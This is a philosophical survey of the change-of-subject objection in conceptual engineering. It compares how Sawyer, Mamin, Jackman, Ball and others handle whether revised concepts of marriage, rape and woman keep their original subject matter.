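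Sawyer argues in *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering* that conceptual engineers are usually trying to change a conception, her term for the set of beliefs that a person or community associates with a concept. The community's conception shapes the linguistic meaning. Someone who proposes a new definition of belief or marriage is offering a new theory of belief or marriage. This contradicts the first premise of Kocurek's argument, that to engineer a concept is only ever to replace it.

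An orthodox externalist might do without the descriptive meaning and say that the extension of "rape" always included rape within marriage, but people had false beliefs about it. Sawyer objects that this leaves no notion of meaning that tracks how people actually used the word. Reiland (2023), in *Meaning change*, takes the orthodox side. He thinks that linguistic meaning is only what a competent speaker has to know, which includes no theory of the subject, so "whale" kept its meaning when people learned that whales are mammals. But he attributes much of his disagreement with Sawyer to her unusual use of "meaning". They agree that people's understanding of a topic can change a great deal while the topic stays the same, which is the point that matters for the change-of-subject objection.

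### Meat and marriage

Some words do change their subject. "Meat" once meant food in general and now means animal flesh that people eat. People used to accept the sentence "Bread is a form of meat" and now reject it, but nobody has changed their mind about bread. Mamin turns the example into an argument between speakers from the two periods about whether apples are meat. Once they learn that the word has changed its meaning, they have nothing left to argue about.

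People also used to accept the sentence "Whales are fish" and now reject it, but here Sawyer thinks people in the two periods really disagree. She is answering a puzzle from Mark Sainsbury. If the sentence means the same now as it did in ancient times, its meaning does not follow its use, because the use has changed. If it means something different, there seems to be no disagreement. Sawyer answers that the meaning has changed but the thought has not.

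Sawyer counts marriage as a case of this second kind, and Mamin again supplies the conversation. A speaker from a time when "marriage" covered only different-sex couples says that same-sex couples cannot marry, and a speaker from today says they can. Telling them that the word now covers more couples would not end the argument, since the first speaker could reply that people have started to misuse it. On her account, these two speakers share the concept MARRIAGE but have different conceptions of it, whereas the two who argued about apples used different concepts.

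Mamin doubts that the contrast is so stable. Suppose vegetarians campaign to restore the old, broad sense of "meat" so that animal flesh will seem less important in our diet, and butchers resist them. The two sides may argue about whether apples are meat, and they will not stop when someone points out that they use the word differently, because they are arguing about how people should use it. Mamin concludes that whether a dispute has a single subject depends on people's interests and the context, so a persisting concept is an implausible explanation of why it has one.

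This objection changes what "subject matter" means. The vegetarians and the butchers share a topic, but it is the word "meat" and the effects of using it one way or another. Neither side thinks the other has failed to notice what meat really is. Elsewhere in the paper Mamin equates subject matter with reference, and by that standard the campaign's new sense of "meat" has no subject in common with the old one. Sawyer can therefore keep her verdict on the original case.

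The example weakens the test that made marriage seem different from meat, which was whether the dispute would continue after the change in meaning was explained. The dispute about "meat" now continues too, even though there is no common referent. People kept arguing about marriage after everyone understood the two definitions, but that doesn't show they were arguing about a single thing. They might have been arguing about which relationships should have a valuable name and the rights that come with it.

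### How a whole community can be wrong

Burge's arthritis patient was alone in his error. Sawyer uses an example from a paper Burge published in 1986 to illustrate an error that everyone shares. Someone knows that people define sofas as furniture for sitting on, but suspects that everyone is mistaken and that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. The suspicion is strange, but we can understand it. Since this person fully understands what the word "sofa" means, the doubt must be about sofas themselves.

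Sawyer uses this case in *The role of concepts in fixing language* to distinguish two standards. One is convention, which people meet by using a word as their community does. The other is truth about the thing itself, which a whole community can fail to meet. If convention were the only standard, she argues, nobody could criticise a convention for getting marriage or belief wrong, and every change in usage would be drift like that of "meat". The distinction also gives conceptual engineers two independent ways to succeed: people may accept a proposed definition, or the definition may be true.

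Sawyer allows for very large errors. Scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and now hold that they can be divided. Nothing could satisfy both descriptions, so the word's old and new extensions have no members in common. Yet she thinks scientists were investigating atoms throughout. A person could even have the concept CAT while believing that cats are robots. The examples through which people acquire a concept limit how wrong they can be. They can misjudge a few of these, as when someone mistakes fool's gold for gold. But if most of their standard examples had been something other than gold, she doubts that their concept would have been of gold.

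This is easy to accept about atoms and gold, whose nature doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Social kinds depend on human practices, but Sawyer replies that her account does not require a kind to be independent of our minds. It is enough that the whole community could be wrong about it. Social class, for example, exists only because people live together in certain ways. But social scientists still have to find out how income, wealth, education and occupation combine to determine a person's class, and how class affects life expectancy, because nobody stipulated these things.

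This is good evidence that people can be collectively wrong about how a social kind works and what it causes, but weaker evidence that they can be wrong about who belongs to it. Economists might discover, to everyone's surprise, that marriage makes people richer. It is harder to imagine what finding would show that two men had been married all along.

### A new concept for the old referent

Mamin's objections to Haslanger draw on his view that concepts are ways of thinking. On this view, EQUILATERAL TRIANGLE and EQUIANGULAR TRIANGLE apply to the same figures, but they are different concepts because thinking of a triangle's sides is different from thinking of its angles. So if people come to think of marriage in a new way, they have replaced one concept with another. Mamin compares this to the melting of a glacier, which persists while one state of it gives way to the next. Our thinking likewise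 persists, and concepts are the states it passes through.

Mamin therefore defends Kocurek's first premise and has to deny the second, that replacing a concept changes the topic. He does so by using "extension" more narrowly than other philosophers. For him, a concept's extension is what people pick out when they apply it, and its referent is what the concept is really about. People may grasp the referent only in part, overlooking some of what belongs to it and including things that do not.

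He also distinguishes an ideal referent from an approximate one (he writes "approximative"). The ideal referent of a concept of mass is what mass really is, and only a concept from an ideal theory would be sure to pick out exactly that. We do not have such a theory, so we rely on the approximate referent, which is the extension of our present concept and our best estimate of the ideal referent. Mamin's central claim is that our concept and the older one it replaced share this approximate referent.

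He takes this idea from Andreas Bartels, who developed it in a 1994 book with detailed case studies from physics. Bartels starts from the fact that Newton's and Einstein's theories compete, which they could not do unless some of their central concepts referred to the same things. He therefore disagrees with a view associated with Thomas Kuhn, that the theories cannot really be compared because Newton and Einstein understood mass so differently. Bartels connects such concepts in what he calls a chain of meaning. A later concept embeds an earlier one if, roughly, one can stand in for the other when the conditions for applying the earlier concept approximately hold.

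In Mamin's simplified version of the example, Newton's concept of mass applies only to material bodies, whereas Einstein's followers can also ascribe mass to a black hole. If we consider only material bodies, we can equate the Newtonians' calculations and predictions with those of Einstein's followers. It then makes sense to say that the Newtonians got many things right about mass, and that they were referring to what physicists refer to now, without knowing its full nature. By contrast, Mamin thinks that OXYGEN does not embed PHLOGISTON, the concept of a substance that chemists once believed burning things give off, so chemists who gave up PHLOGISTON for OXYGEN changed the subject.

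Mamin applies the same reasoning to marriage. The old concept, MARRIAGE, excluded same-sex couples, and the new one, MARRIAGE*, includes them. Their extensions differ, but both refer to the kind that we now pick out with MARRIAGE*. People who used the old concept had grasped part of what marriage is but wrongly left out some couples. The new concept may also be wrong, since it is only our best estimate. Mamin does not think that agreeing on the estimate makes it true, whereas Derek Ball holds that later agreement helps settle what a word meant earlier. People adopted Einstein's concept because of how they took the world to be, and Mamin thinks we hold our concepts of marriage and rape for the same sort of reason.

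### "Rape" before and after the change

RAPE is the concept held by people who thought that a husband could not rape his wife, and RAPE* is the concept held by people who recognise that he can. On Mamin's account, the extension of RAPE left out forced sex within marriage. The extension of RAPE* includes it and is our best estimate of what rape is, so it gives the referent of both concepts. A judge who applied RAPE therefore failed to recognise some of the acts that his concept referred to.

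On Sawyer's account, there was only ever one concept. The exclusion of rape within marriage was part of the linguistic meaning of "rape", which reflected the community's mistaken conception, and people changed that meaning when they saw the mistake. Rapes within marriage may have gone unrecognised, she writes, "but they were acts of rape nonetheless". Both philosophers can therefore say that the judge was wrong about rape itself, whether he had our concept or an earlier one. Haslanger could not establish this by appealing to a change of content.

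The verdict still depends on the claim that his word or concept referred to something that included forced sex within marriage. Sawyer's main argument is that otherwise we would have to accept a kind of relativism, on which people who denied that husbands could rape were right in their own terms. That is a reason to hope she is right, but it does not show what those people were referring to. In a footnote to her reply to Cappelen, Sawyer argues more directly that the old theory of rape was false because it got the moral facts wrong, for example about property and consent.

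Reiland similarly argues that "rape", like "murder", is a moral term, so we would stop calling an act rape if we decided it was not wrong at all. He concludes that people in the nineteenth century were mistaken to deny that rape could occur within marriage. But even if every rape is necessarily wrong, it doesn't follow that every act of forced sex is rape. In the nineteenth century, the word could have named a narrower wrong, committed only against a woman who was not the man's wife. People could have condemned a husband's violence under another name, or not condemned it at all.

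Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, justified the marital exemption by claiming that a wife, by marrying, gave consent that she could not take back. His statement of the exemption influenced courts for more than two centuries. His reasoning suggests that he understood rape as sex without consent and had a false belief about what wives had consented to. If so, his concept of rape already covered nonconsensual sex within marriage, and his error about consent kept him from seeing this.

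The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, is evidence against a constant referent. It defined rape as something a man does to a female "not his wife", so the exclusion was part of the definition and did not follow from a belief about consent. Reiland notes that legislators can redefine a legal term, which may then differ in meaning from the moral word that sounds the same. The claim that the referent stayed constant is therefore more convincing for the ordinary word, which people used to condemn a wrong, than for the word in every statute.

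### Whether marriage has a nature of its own

Mamin admits that his treatment of marriage assumes that marriage exists, perhaps as a social kind, independently of what either group thinks it is. Otherwise MARRIAGE and MARRIAGE* could not have the same referent. If the assumption is false, he says, marriage is not a case in which we can ask for sameness of subject matter, and he invites sceptical readers to consider the example of rape instead.

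The assumption is stronger than it may look, because it requires a fact about marriage, beyond what the law allowed, that the legislators missed. When his present-day speaker says that same-sex couples could always marry, "could" does not mean that the law allowed it, since in most places it did not.

Marriage might instead resemble salad. People once thought of salad as a cold dish made mostly of leafy greens, but now they also call some warm dishes without greens salads. Nobody thinks nineteenth-century cooks were wrong about what salad is, because salad is more or less whatever people treat as salad. Reiland says mass error about such a thing seems impossible. He also reports that Sawyer, in a 2021 paper, accepts that our own practice of classifying determines what falls under some concepts, while the world determines what falls under concepts of natural kinds. If MARRIAGE belongs with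 SALAD, nobody discovered anything about marriage when it was opened to same-sex couples, and people who had said such couples could not marry were not mistaken at the time.

Reiland does not think that this is obviously right, and calls marriage a hard case. He asks whether "marry" changed what it covered when legislators recognised interracial marriages, or whether some people merely came to understand marriage better. Anthropologists have counted many kinds of relationship as marriages, including group marriages, temporary marriages and marriages to the dead. This variety makes it easier to believe that marriage is a general kind, wider than any one society's idea of it, and that a society could be wrong about it. But if marriage is that varied, anyone who now defines it as a union of two people is also mistaken. Sawyer could accept this, since she thinks that a revised theory may fall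 short too.

Sawyer also suggests that theories of social kinds can be true or false because these kinds are connected with moral truths. This supports her account better for rape than for marriage. A woman whose husband forced her to have sex suffered the wrong of rape, whatever the law called it. But legal marriage is a status that a community grants, and a community can withhold a status unjustly without being mistaken about who has it. For example, it was unjust to deny women the vote, but it was true that those women were not legally voters.

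So the injustice of excluding same-sex couples does not show that "marriage" already referred to something that included them. A defender of constant reference would do better to say that the word refers to a kind of relationship that the law recognises but does not create. On this view, two women who had shared a home and brought up children together for thirty years might have been married even though the law did not recognise it. Some people find that a natural description. A religious conservative can also accept this view, and conclude that the law now recognises as marriages some relationships that are not marriages.

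### What stops a later concept from claiming the earlier referent

Suppose that a future society restores the marital exemption and public opinion follows. Its members could say that their concept gives the best estimate of what rape is, and that we were wrong to apply ours to husbands. Mamin answers that whose concept supplies the common referent is a question of fact that a theory of conceptual engineering cannot settle, so we have to take a side in the moral argument. This is reasonable, but it means that a later concept supplies the common referent only if it is better, not just because it came later.

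The answer creates a problem for how Mamin states his view. He quotes Rick Santorum, a conservative American politician, who compared redefining marriage to calling a tree a car and said that the redefinition would not change the essential nature of marriage. Mamin remarks that if Santorum agreed that the two concepts share a referent, he would have to agree that MARRIAGE* comes closer to what marriage is, and the debate would be over. But people who disagree can normally agree on what they are discussing before they settle who is right. Two astronomers can agree that they are arguing about Mars while disagreeing about whether it ever had life. Mamin could avoid the problem by making the ideal referent the shared subject, so that both sides are talking about whatever marriage really is. The approximate referent would then be only our guess about that subject, and Santorum would have his own.

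The informal version of embedding that Mamin uses excludes too few later concepts, although it does exclude OXYGEN as a successor to PHLOGISTON. If we consider only the goods on a butcher's stall, the old concept of meat as food in general and the modern concept of meat as animal flesh apply to the same things, so either could stand in for the other. By that test the modern concept embeds the old one, and people who called bread meat were referring to animal flesh and making a mistake about bread, which nobody believes. Several rival concepts could also embed MARRIAGE, including one that adds only same-sex couples and one that adds polygamous households as well, because they all apply to the couples whom people used to call married.

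Sawyer's requirement about examples deals better with meat. When the word meant food in general, its standard examples would have included bread and apples as well as beef, so being flesh was not what they had in common. The requirement is less useful for marriage, where nearly all the old examples were couples of one man and one woman. Those couples shared a property that only a man and a woman can have together, as well as properties that any two people can have, and contact with them does not determine which of these the concept represented. Sawyer acknowledges that there is more to say about how to tell a better understanding of one subject from a shift of attention to a related one, but leaves the question for another occasion.

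## Ball and Jackman: later agreement settles what a word meant earlier

Temporal externalists think that what a word means now depends partly on how people will use it later. On their view, later usage can settle what past examples leave open. For instance, an agreement about marriage in this century could settle whether people in the last century used "marriage" to refer to a bond that only a man and a woman can form or to one that any two people can.

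### Planes on the island

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, takes his main example from the philosopher Mark Wilson. On a remote island, all birds fly and nothing else does. The druids who live there have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Nothing they have said or done favours "bird" over "flying thing" as the meaning of the word. One day a druid named Edwin sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands and turns out to be a machine, he concludes that some aves are not alive. He thinks he always meant "flying thing" by "ave" and that his earlier belief about aves was false.

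Suppose instead that Edwin had first seen a plane on the ground. He would have said that it was not an ave, and when it took off, he would have concluded that some things other than aves can fly. He would then have thought that he had always meant "bird". He doesn't think he has changed the meaning of his word in either case, yet what he thinks he always meant depends on where the plane was when he first saw it.

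Jackman accepts what Edwin says in both cases, so what Edwin meant before he saw any planes depends on what he did afterwards. What a speaker meant can also depend on what other people do later. If a neighbour relied on Edwin's knowledge of aves and died before the first plane arrived, Edwin's later usage settles what the neighbour was talking about.

Jackman addresses his argument to people who already accept the externalism of the 1970s. Kripke held that past speakers help fix what a name refers to, and Burge held that a speaker's contemporaries do the same for "arthritis". Both treat a speaker as taking part in a shared practice that lasts through time. Jackman thinks it would be arbitrary to end the practice at the moment of speaking, since by tomorrow today's remark will be part of past usage.

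Later usage doesn't always settle what a word meant earlier. "Girl" once applied to children of either sex, and nobody concludes that people who called boys girls were making a mistake. To exclude such cases, Jackman defines an equilibrium as a consistent set of applications of a word and beliefs about its subject. An equilibrium is accessible if it keeps enough of the speakers' entrenched beliefs and applications, and no rival keeps significantly more. If usage moves to an accessible equilibrium, the word had the resulting meaning all along, but if usage moves anywhere else, the meaning has changed, as it did with "girl".

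On this view, later agreement can settle what a word meant earlier without the future acting on the past. Jackman compares it to a lottery. If John buys a ticket on Monday and its number is drawn on Saturday, then he bought the winning ticket on Monday, although the draw did not cause anything to happen that day.

Jackman also separates what a word means from whether its meaning is settled. He pictures the future as branching histories, and calls a word's extension settled at a moment if it is the same in every history that runs through that moment. Suppose Edwin first saw a plane in 1998, on the ground. Then he already meant bird in 1987, but this was not yet settled, because in other histories he would have seen a plane in the sky first. Jackman accepts that if the druids had died out before any planes arrived, or had split into two communities that resolved the matter differently, the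 original word would have had no determinate meaning.

Other theories can describe Edwin without appealing to the future. On Hartry Field's theory of partial reference, "ave" at first refers partly to birds and partly to flying things. "Some aves are tasty" is true because it is true on both readings, while "All aves lay eggs" is neither true nor false. The word changes its meaning when Edwin first encounters a plane, so on this theory even a natural way of making a word precise changes what it refers to. Jackman admits that there may be no conclusive argument against Field, but he claims that philosophers who accept that past speakers and neighbours influence what a word means have little reason to exclude future speakers.

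### What this offers the conceptual engineer

Cappelen objected to Haslanger that revealing the meaning a word already has doesn't improve that meaning. *Construction and continuity* (Jackman 2020) presents the problem as a choice between creativity and continuity. Philosophers who create new concepts lose touch with the old questions, while those who keep the old questions merely describe the concepts they have. Temporal externalism is meant to allow both creativity and continuity. If people adopt an engineer's proposal, their adoption helps determine what the word meant all along.

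Jackman thinks that philosophical words often leave room for this because people's general beliefs conflict with the way they apply the words. People may believe that knowledge requires certainty, but say they know things they are not certain of. They may believe that freedom is incompatible with determinism, but call some acts free that they also think were determined. People can resolve such a conflict in more than one way, and Jackman allows practical considerations of the kind Haslanger emphasises to help them choose.

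Cappelen thinks this view offers engineers little comfort, because people could keep refining what our words mean after we are dead. Jackman replies that we can have some influence on a meaning without having complete control over it.

### The purpose of marriage

In *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change* (2020), Derek Ball reaches a similar view by looking at how people argue. He uses the dispute over same-sex marriage to test whether people who revise an analysis have changed the meaning of the word. Opponents who accuse supporters of redefining marriage usually think that a law for same-sex couples could only regulate something other than marriage. The question is therefore whether a law allowing two men to marry would make sense, not what the law used to allow. So Ball only has to say that "marriage" already referred to something two men could have entered if the law had let them,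 not that any two men were married in 1900.

Suppose an opponent says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. Ball thinks that a good interpretation of the debate should make it reasonable for her to believe what she is saying, and should make it relevant to the dispute. Now suppose that the supporter has changed the subject. Then there are two things to talk about: narrow marriage, which only a man and a woman can enter, and wide marriage, which is also open to same-sex couples. The opponent's remark has two possible readings:

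1. She is talking about narrow marriage. Her claim may be true, and she may know that it is. But the supporter can agree with it and still say that people should use the word for wide marriage, so the claim is irrelevant.
2. She has adopted the supporter's meaning for the sake of argument, and is talking about wide marriage. Her claim is then an obvious falsehood. It does not follow from the supporter's view either, so it cannot serve to show that the view has an absurd consequence.

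Neither reading gives her a good reason to speak. Yet her remark is normal, and a supporter will usually feel a need to answer it, perhaps by pointing out that elderly couples can marry. Ball calls this reasoning the "argument argument" and concludes that the two sides mean the same thing by "marriage".

Ball considers the reply that they are really arguing about how to use a word. People sometimes use ordinary sentences for this purpose. If a newcomer to an Antarctic research station asks whether it is cold, a colleague can point at the thermometer and say that it isn't. Both can see the temperature, so the colleague is explaining how people at the station use "cold". Ball grants that something similar happens in disputes about marriage, but he cannot see how the remark about children would persuade anyone to use "marriage" for narrow marriage.

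Another possible reply is that both sides are confused. Ball compares them with someone who stipulates that tails count as legs and then announces that horses have five legs. If a friend objects that horses have four, the speaker should sensibly agree that this is true in the friend's sense of "leg". Supporters of same-sex marriage could respond to the remark about children in the same way, but they typically dispute it, and Ball doubts that so many people are confused about what they are doing.

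Ball dismisses the first reading too quickly. Suppose the members of a tennis club are debating whether to admit squash players, and one says that the club's purpose is to play tennis. She is describing the club as it is, but her remark clearly bears on what it should become. Likewise, a claim about the purpose of narrow marriage could be a reason to leave the institution and its name alone, and a supporter who mentions elderly couples could be disputing that claim. So the relevance of the remark does not prove that both sides mean the same thing. But it is harder to explain, on the first reading, why each side thinks the other is saying something false about marriage.

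### How accepting a sentence can fix a meaning

Sawyer agrees with Ball that the two sides of a debate share a subject. But Ball also thinks the outcome of the debate helps determine what that subject is, so he needs to explain how accepting a sentence can give a word its meaning.

Ball begins with someone who holds up a rod and stipulates that "The length of this rod is one metre" is true. The stipulation picks out, from all the lengths "metre" might have named, the only one that makes the sentence true, without changing the rod's length. Ball calls a sentence metasemantically analytic with respect to a word if stipulating that the sentence is true partly fixes the word's meaning. On the traditional view of analytic truth, "Bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what its words mean, whereas in Ball's sense the words have their meanings partly because people hold the sentence true.

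A sentence of this kind need not be obvious to everyone who understands the word. On Kripke's account, speakers can use a name whose introduction they know nothing about, as long as the right chain of communication connects them to it. Haslanger's definition could therefore be metasemantically analytic with respect to "woman" even if most competent speakers reject it. If a stipulation can fix the meaning of a word for people who have never heard of it, Ball sees no reason why it has to come before they use the word. He then argues as follows:

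1. The word means the same before and after people accept a revised analysis.
2. A successful analysis helps to fix what the word means.
3. So a successful analysis helps to fix what the word meant before anyone accepted it.

Sawyer rejects the first premise, which Ball bases on the argument argument. On her view, the linguistic meaning of "marriage" changes when the community accepts a new analysis, but the two sides can still argue about marriage because they share a concept. She agrees with Ball that acceptance helps fix linguistic meaning, but denies that it helps determine the topic, which she takes to be a property that people were already thinking about.

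### Preferring the end of the debate

Ball defends the role of acceptance by criticising the view he calls "meaning is use now", on which a speaker's present dispositions to apply or withhold a word determine its extension. Suppose that someone who thought marriage required a man and a woman permanently changes her mind after hearing a good argument, as does nearly everyone else. She will naturally say that she used to think two women could not marry each other, but now sees that she was wrong. If present dispositions fix meaning, her old belief was about narrow marriage, so she is mistaken to say that it was wrong. Ball thinks a theory should avoid this result unless there is some sign she is confused or has misremembered.

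Ball also considers a case in which a revision fails. Someone who thinks that being a woman is a matter of having two X chromosomes examines Haslanger's analysis and rejects it. Other speakers reject it too, and eventually its proponents give it up. In this case, he thinks, "woman" referred to a biological kind all along.

People accepted the new analysis of marriage and rejected the new analysis of "woman", and Ball thinks that this obvious difference fixes the meanings. He considers people's existing dispositions to respond to arguments too messy to explain both results, since the same person might find an argument convincing in one mood or from one speaker but not another.

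Ball then argues that either the facts that fix meaning must all be in place when a debate begins, or the debate itself can help to supply them. If they must all be in place at the start, and people at that point accept that marriage is the union of one man and one woman, nobody can defend same-sex marriage without changing the subject. Ball thinks it would be perverse to say that people who changed their minds for apparently good reasons were all making a mistake. They have considered more evidence by the end of the debate, so, other things being equal, we should prefer their later views.

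He applies the same principle to the opponent's remark about children, which he assesses differently depending on how the debate ends:

| How the debate ends | What "marriage" meant during it | The remark about children |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent convinces the supporter | A union that only a man and a woman can enter | Relevant, and may be true |
| The supporter convinces the opponent | A union that same-sex couples can also enter | Relevant, but false |
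| Both agree that they were talking past each other | Different things for each speaker | No real challenge to the supporter |

The last row matters because Ball allows that debates can be merely verbal. If both sides come to think that their debate was merely verbal, their agreement can make that true. The supporter should then conclude that she didn't need to argue about elderly couples.

Many debates, especially in philosophy, end in none of these ways, and Ball makes no definite prediction about them. He says that past, present and future usage all have some weight, as do the speakers' surroundings and perhaps how natural each candidate kind is. At the end of his paper he asks whether women are oppressed by definition, and answers that it depends on whether the proponents of Haslanger's analysis convince us. This also leaves the actual dispute about marriage open. Many countries now let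 same-sex couples marry and many do not, and churches also disagree. If these communities have really split, Jackman's rule about the druids implies that the word they inherited had no determinate meaning on this point.

Jackman's conditions create a further problem for the example. In 1900 the belief that marriage joins a man and a woman was deeply entrenched, and a narrow meaning would have preserved more of people's beliefs than a wide one. So the wide meaning may not have been accessible, and "marriage" may have changed its meaning as "girl" did. In a later paper, Jackman adds that if speakers have already considered a possibility and formed a clear intention about it, their usage typically settles the matter. The druids had never thought about planes, whereas people in 1900 knew that same-sex couples existed, and many were sure that such couples could not marry. Anyone applying Jackman's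 view to marriage has to argue that other beliefs, perhaps about love, companionship and a shared home, were entrenched enough to favor the wide meaning.

### Whether speakers defer to the future

Jackman's "Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice" (2005) replies to "Against Temporal Externalism" (2000), in which Jessica Brown criticised his proposal. Brown argued that giving a word a constant and determinate meaning is an advantage only if the word seems to have one. "Bald" seems vague, and "gay" has clearly changed its meaning, since nobody thinks we have discovered that cheerful heterosexuals were never gay in the old sense. Jackman agrees about these words, but says that Edwin's case is different because Edwin thinks he meant one definite thing throughout.

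Brown's more serious objection was that speakers do not defer to future usage. Her example was the name "Grant's zebra". Zoologists introduced it around 1820 for a Kenyan zebra with striped feet, and might have extended it to a whole species if they had explored Africa in a different order. Suppose linguists in 1820 had a well-supported theory that predicted the wider use. If temporal externalism were true, their prediction would be evidence against the statement that Grant's zebras have striped feet, since some members of the species lack them. But zoologists would surely have thought the prediction irrelevant to zebras, and taken it to show that the name would change its meaning.

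Jackman accepts that they would react this way, but denies that the case tests his view. He distinguishes changes of usage with epistemic causes from those with pragmatic causes. "Zipper" went from being a brand name to a general word because the brand was so successful, and this pragmatic change gave nobody a reason to think an earlier belief was false. An epistemic change brings people's beliefs into line with new evidence or with one another. If a zoologist predicted that people would stop calling sloths mammals because sloths had turned out to be cold-blooded egg layers, we would take this as evidence that we were wrong about sloths. The linguists' theory would almost certainly be about pragmatic changes, whereas Jackman lets only epistemic changes affect what a word meant before.

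The sloth example gives him little support, because any externalist can say that the zoologist has discovered something about sloths. Temporal externalism differs from other forms of externalism only where people could resolve a conflict in their usage in two equally reasonable ways, and there, those who choose one way know no more than those who would have chosen the other. Jackman replies that either result improves on the inconsistent usage it replaces, and that a merely possible alternative future is no more relevant than a merely possible community whose doctors use "arthritis" differently. His reply gives earlier speakers a good reason to adopt the later usage if they learn of it, but it is less clear that it shows they already meant the same thing.

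Haukioja (2020), in *Semantic burden-shifting and temporal externalism*, offers a defence based on speakers' dispositions at the time they use a word. He proposes that temporal externalism is true of a speaker's word if she is disposed to reconsider how she uses it when she learns how her community will use it in future, even if she never learns this. Haukioja thinks existing thought experiments give us reason to expect this disposition with some words for natural kinds, and he adds a case of his own to show that it can occur with some proper names. A draft called *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that the disposition requires an underlying belief whose content already includes future events, and that nobody could have such a belief. But a patient can be ready to accept her doctor's diagnosis without any belief about what it will be.

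Haukioja's condition makes the view more plausible for "ave", but not obviously for "marriage". A Victorian bishop who learned that people would one day call two men married might well have said that they would be misusing the word. Hearing their reasons might or might not have changed his mind. On Haukioja's account, this is a question about the bishop and his contemporaries, which our agreement today cannot settle.

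### Whether both sides can be rational

Bantegnie (2020) argues in *What are the debates on same-sex marriage* that the parties to these disputes are contesting what "marriage" and "woman" mean in the law. He prefers a form of externalism in which descriptions still help fix reference. According to Jackman, Bantegnie thinks temporal externalists cannot explain how both sides of such a dispute are rational.

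Ball has a partial answer, because a reasonable belief can turn out to be false. If the supporter wins, the opponent was wrong about marriage, but she may have had good reasons for her view at the time. Ball has more trouble explaining what those reasons supported. On his account, while the debate is open, its outcome will help to determine whether she is right, so a reliable forecast that young people will reject her view on reasonable grounds looks like evidence that it is false. Yet neither side treats a forecast as evidence about the nature of marriage. This resembles Brown's case of the linguists, except that the predicted change here is epistemic, so Jackman cannot set it aside in the same way. Ball could reply that people who agreed only because they had seen the forecast would not have agreed on reasonable grounds. That explains why a forecast should not end the debate, but not why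 it should have no bearing on who is right.

### Whether everyone could be wrong in the end

Sawyer agrees with Ball that we should prefer people's views after an inquiry to their views before it. She thinks we should do so because the later views are more likely to be true of the property in question, but she denies that they determine which property it is. Future speakers could all be mistaken too, however long they have reflected, and she thinks Ball rules this out "by fiat". She also thinks his choice between the beginning and the end of a debate omits the possibility that a property in the world fixed the topic from the start.

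This objection is strong when there is only one good candidate for the word to refer to. No agreement among zoologists could make it true that tigers are a kind of fish, but temporal externalists can accept this. Jackman suggests that by 1750 the use of "gold" may have been settled enough to exclude other interpretations, and Ball allows that the environment helps to fix meaning. Ball also accepts that a community can reach the wrong agreement, since a discussion can go wrong. He is committed only to the claim that where earlier usage and the world leave a question open, people who settle it reasonably and for good cannot all be wrong about it. This is easy to accept about "ave", but harder to accept about marriage or rape if, as Sawyer believes, there are moral facts that people could continue to miss.

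### Agreement for bad reasons

People can also agree because of propaganda, censorship or fear of their neighbours. Some of Ball's remarks seem to let any such agreement fix meaning. For example, he says that acceptance is what makes an analysis successful, at least in simple cases where everyone comes to agree. But when he states his considered view, he describes people who come to accept, on reasonable grounds, that same-sex marriage is possible. Jackman's distinction gives a similar result, since agreement reached through fear does not improve people's beliefs.

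People usually change their opinions for mixed reasons. Someone may accept same-sex marriage partly because of an argument, but also because her brother is gay and her friends now disapprove of anyone who objects. Neither philosopher says how much of an agreement has to rest on good reasons before it can settle what a word meant. It is also unclear which reasons are good. In 2005 Jackman let only epistemic improvements affect earlier meanings, but in 2020 he gave practical considerations a role too. He can reconcile these claims by saying that the conflict in people's beliefs is an epistemic reason to change something, and that practical considerations then decide between changes that would remove the conflict equally well. On that view, Haslanger's political aims can help determine what "woman" already means only if there was such a conflict to begin with.

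The hardest case for the requirement of reasonable grounds is a future society that restores the marital exemption for rape. Suppose its members agree after a long and orderly debate. If they ignored what wives told them or silenced anyone who disagreed, Ball can say that their grounds were unreasonable, so their agreement settles nothing. But suppose they listened to everyone and were still wrong about what a husband may do to his wife. Ball could call this moral error unreasonable too, but then a moral fact independent of their agreement would limit what that agreement can settle. If he does not, he has to allow that their agreement could help make it true that no husband ever raped his wife, unless earlier usage had already settled that some did.

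## Views that do not rely on sameness of reference

Each reply so far depends on a claim about what people's words or concepts referred to before anyone revised them. Such claims are hard to establish for "marriage", "rape" and "woman", so many philosophers have tried to answer the change-of-subject objection without them. Others accept the objection and think that people who want to improve our concepts should do something else.

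### Winning a debate by definition

Frank Jackson, who defends the traditional analysis of concepts, illustrated the objection clearly in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). Philosophers have long argued about whether people can act freely if earlier events determine everything they do. Suppose one of them defines a "free" action as one where the agent would have acted differently if she had chosen to, whatever anyone else means by the word. Many actions are free in this sense even if determinism is true, so he can easily prove that freedom and determinism are compatible. Jackson remarks that this philosopher will not have much of an audience, because people wanted to know about free action as they already understood it.

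Jackson allowed that ordinary concepts can be improved. He suspected that the ordinary concept of free action conflicts with determinism, but he was willing to accept a natural extension of it that avoids the conflict and still serves the old concept's purpose in deciding whom to hold responsible. He objected to people stipulating a new meaning and then claiming to have won the original debate.

Louise Antony raises a similar worry about Haslanger in *Politics, Words, and Concepts* (2024). If we adopt a concept that defines women as people subordinate to men, the thought that women are subordinated becomes true by definition, like the thought that bachelors are unmarried. It then no longer describes an injustice that anyone had to discover.

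Haslanger has a good answer to this. On her definition, the discovery is that society subordinates most females because of their sex, and that still has to be established by evidence. The definition only changes which sentence reports it. Jackson's complaint is harder to answer if the definition is a recommendation, as it was in 2000, than if it is a hypothesis about what "woman" already refers to, because nobody can win a debate merely by announcing a hypothesis. This is an advantage of the reference-preserving reply, but only if the hypothesis can be tested.

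### Whether anyone can revise a concept

Antony agrees with Haslanger that gender is an unjust hierarchy with women in the lower position. But she remembers activists fighting that hierarchy in the 1970s with the concept of woman they already had, and she doesn't see why that concept has become inadequate. She also argues that revising the concept is impossible.

Antony's argument relies on Jerry Fodor's view that people and many other animals think in an inner language whose words are concepts. Convention determines what an English word refers to, so people can change its reference, as Canada's legislators did when they redefined "marriage". Antony argues that people can't change what a concept refers to in this way. To revise the concept WOMAN intentionally, someone would have to think that WOMAN should refer to something else. Antony considers this thought incoherent because WOMAN still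 has its old reference in it. We can combine WOMAN with other concepts to build a more inclusive one, but WOMAN itself doesn't change.

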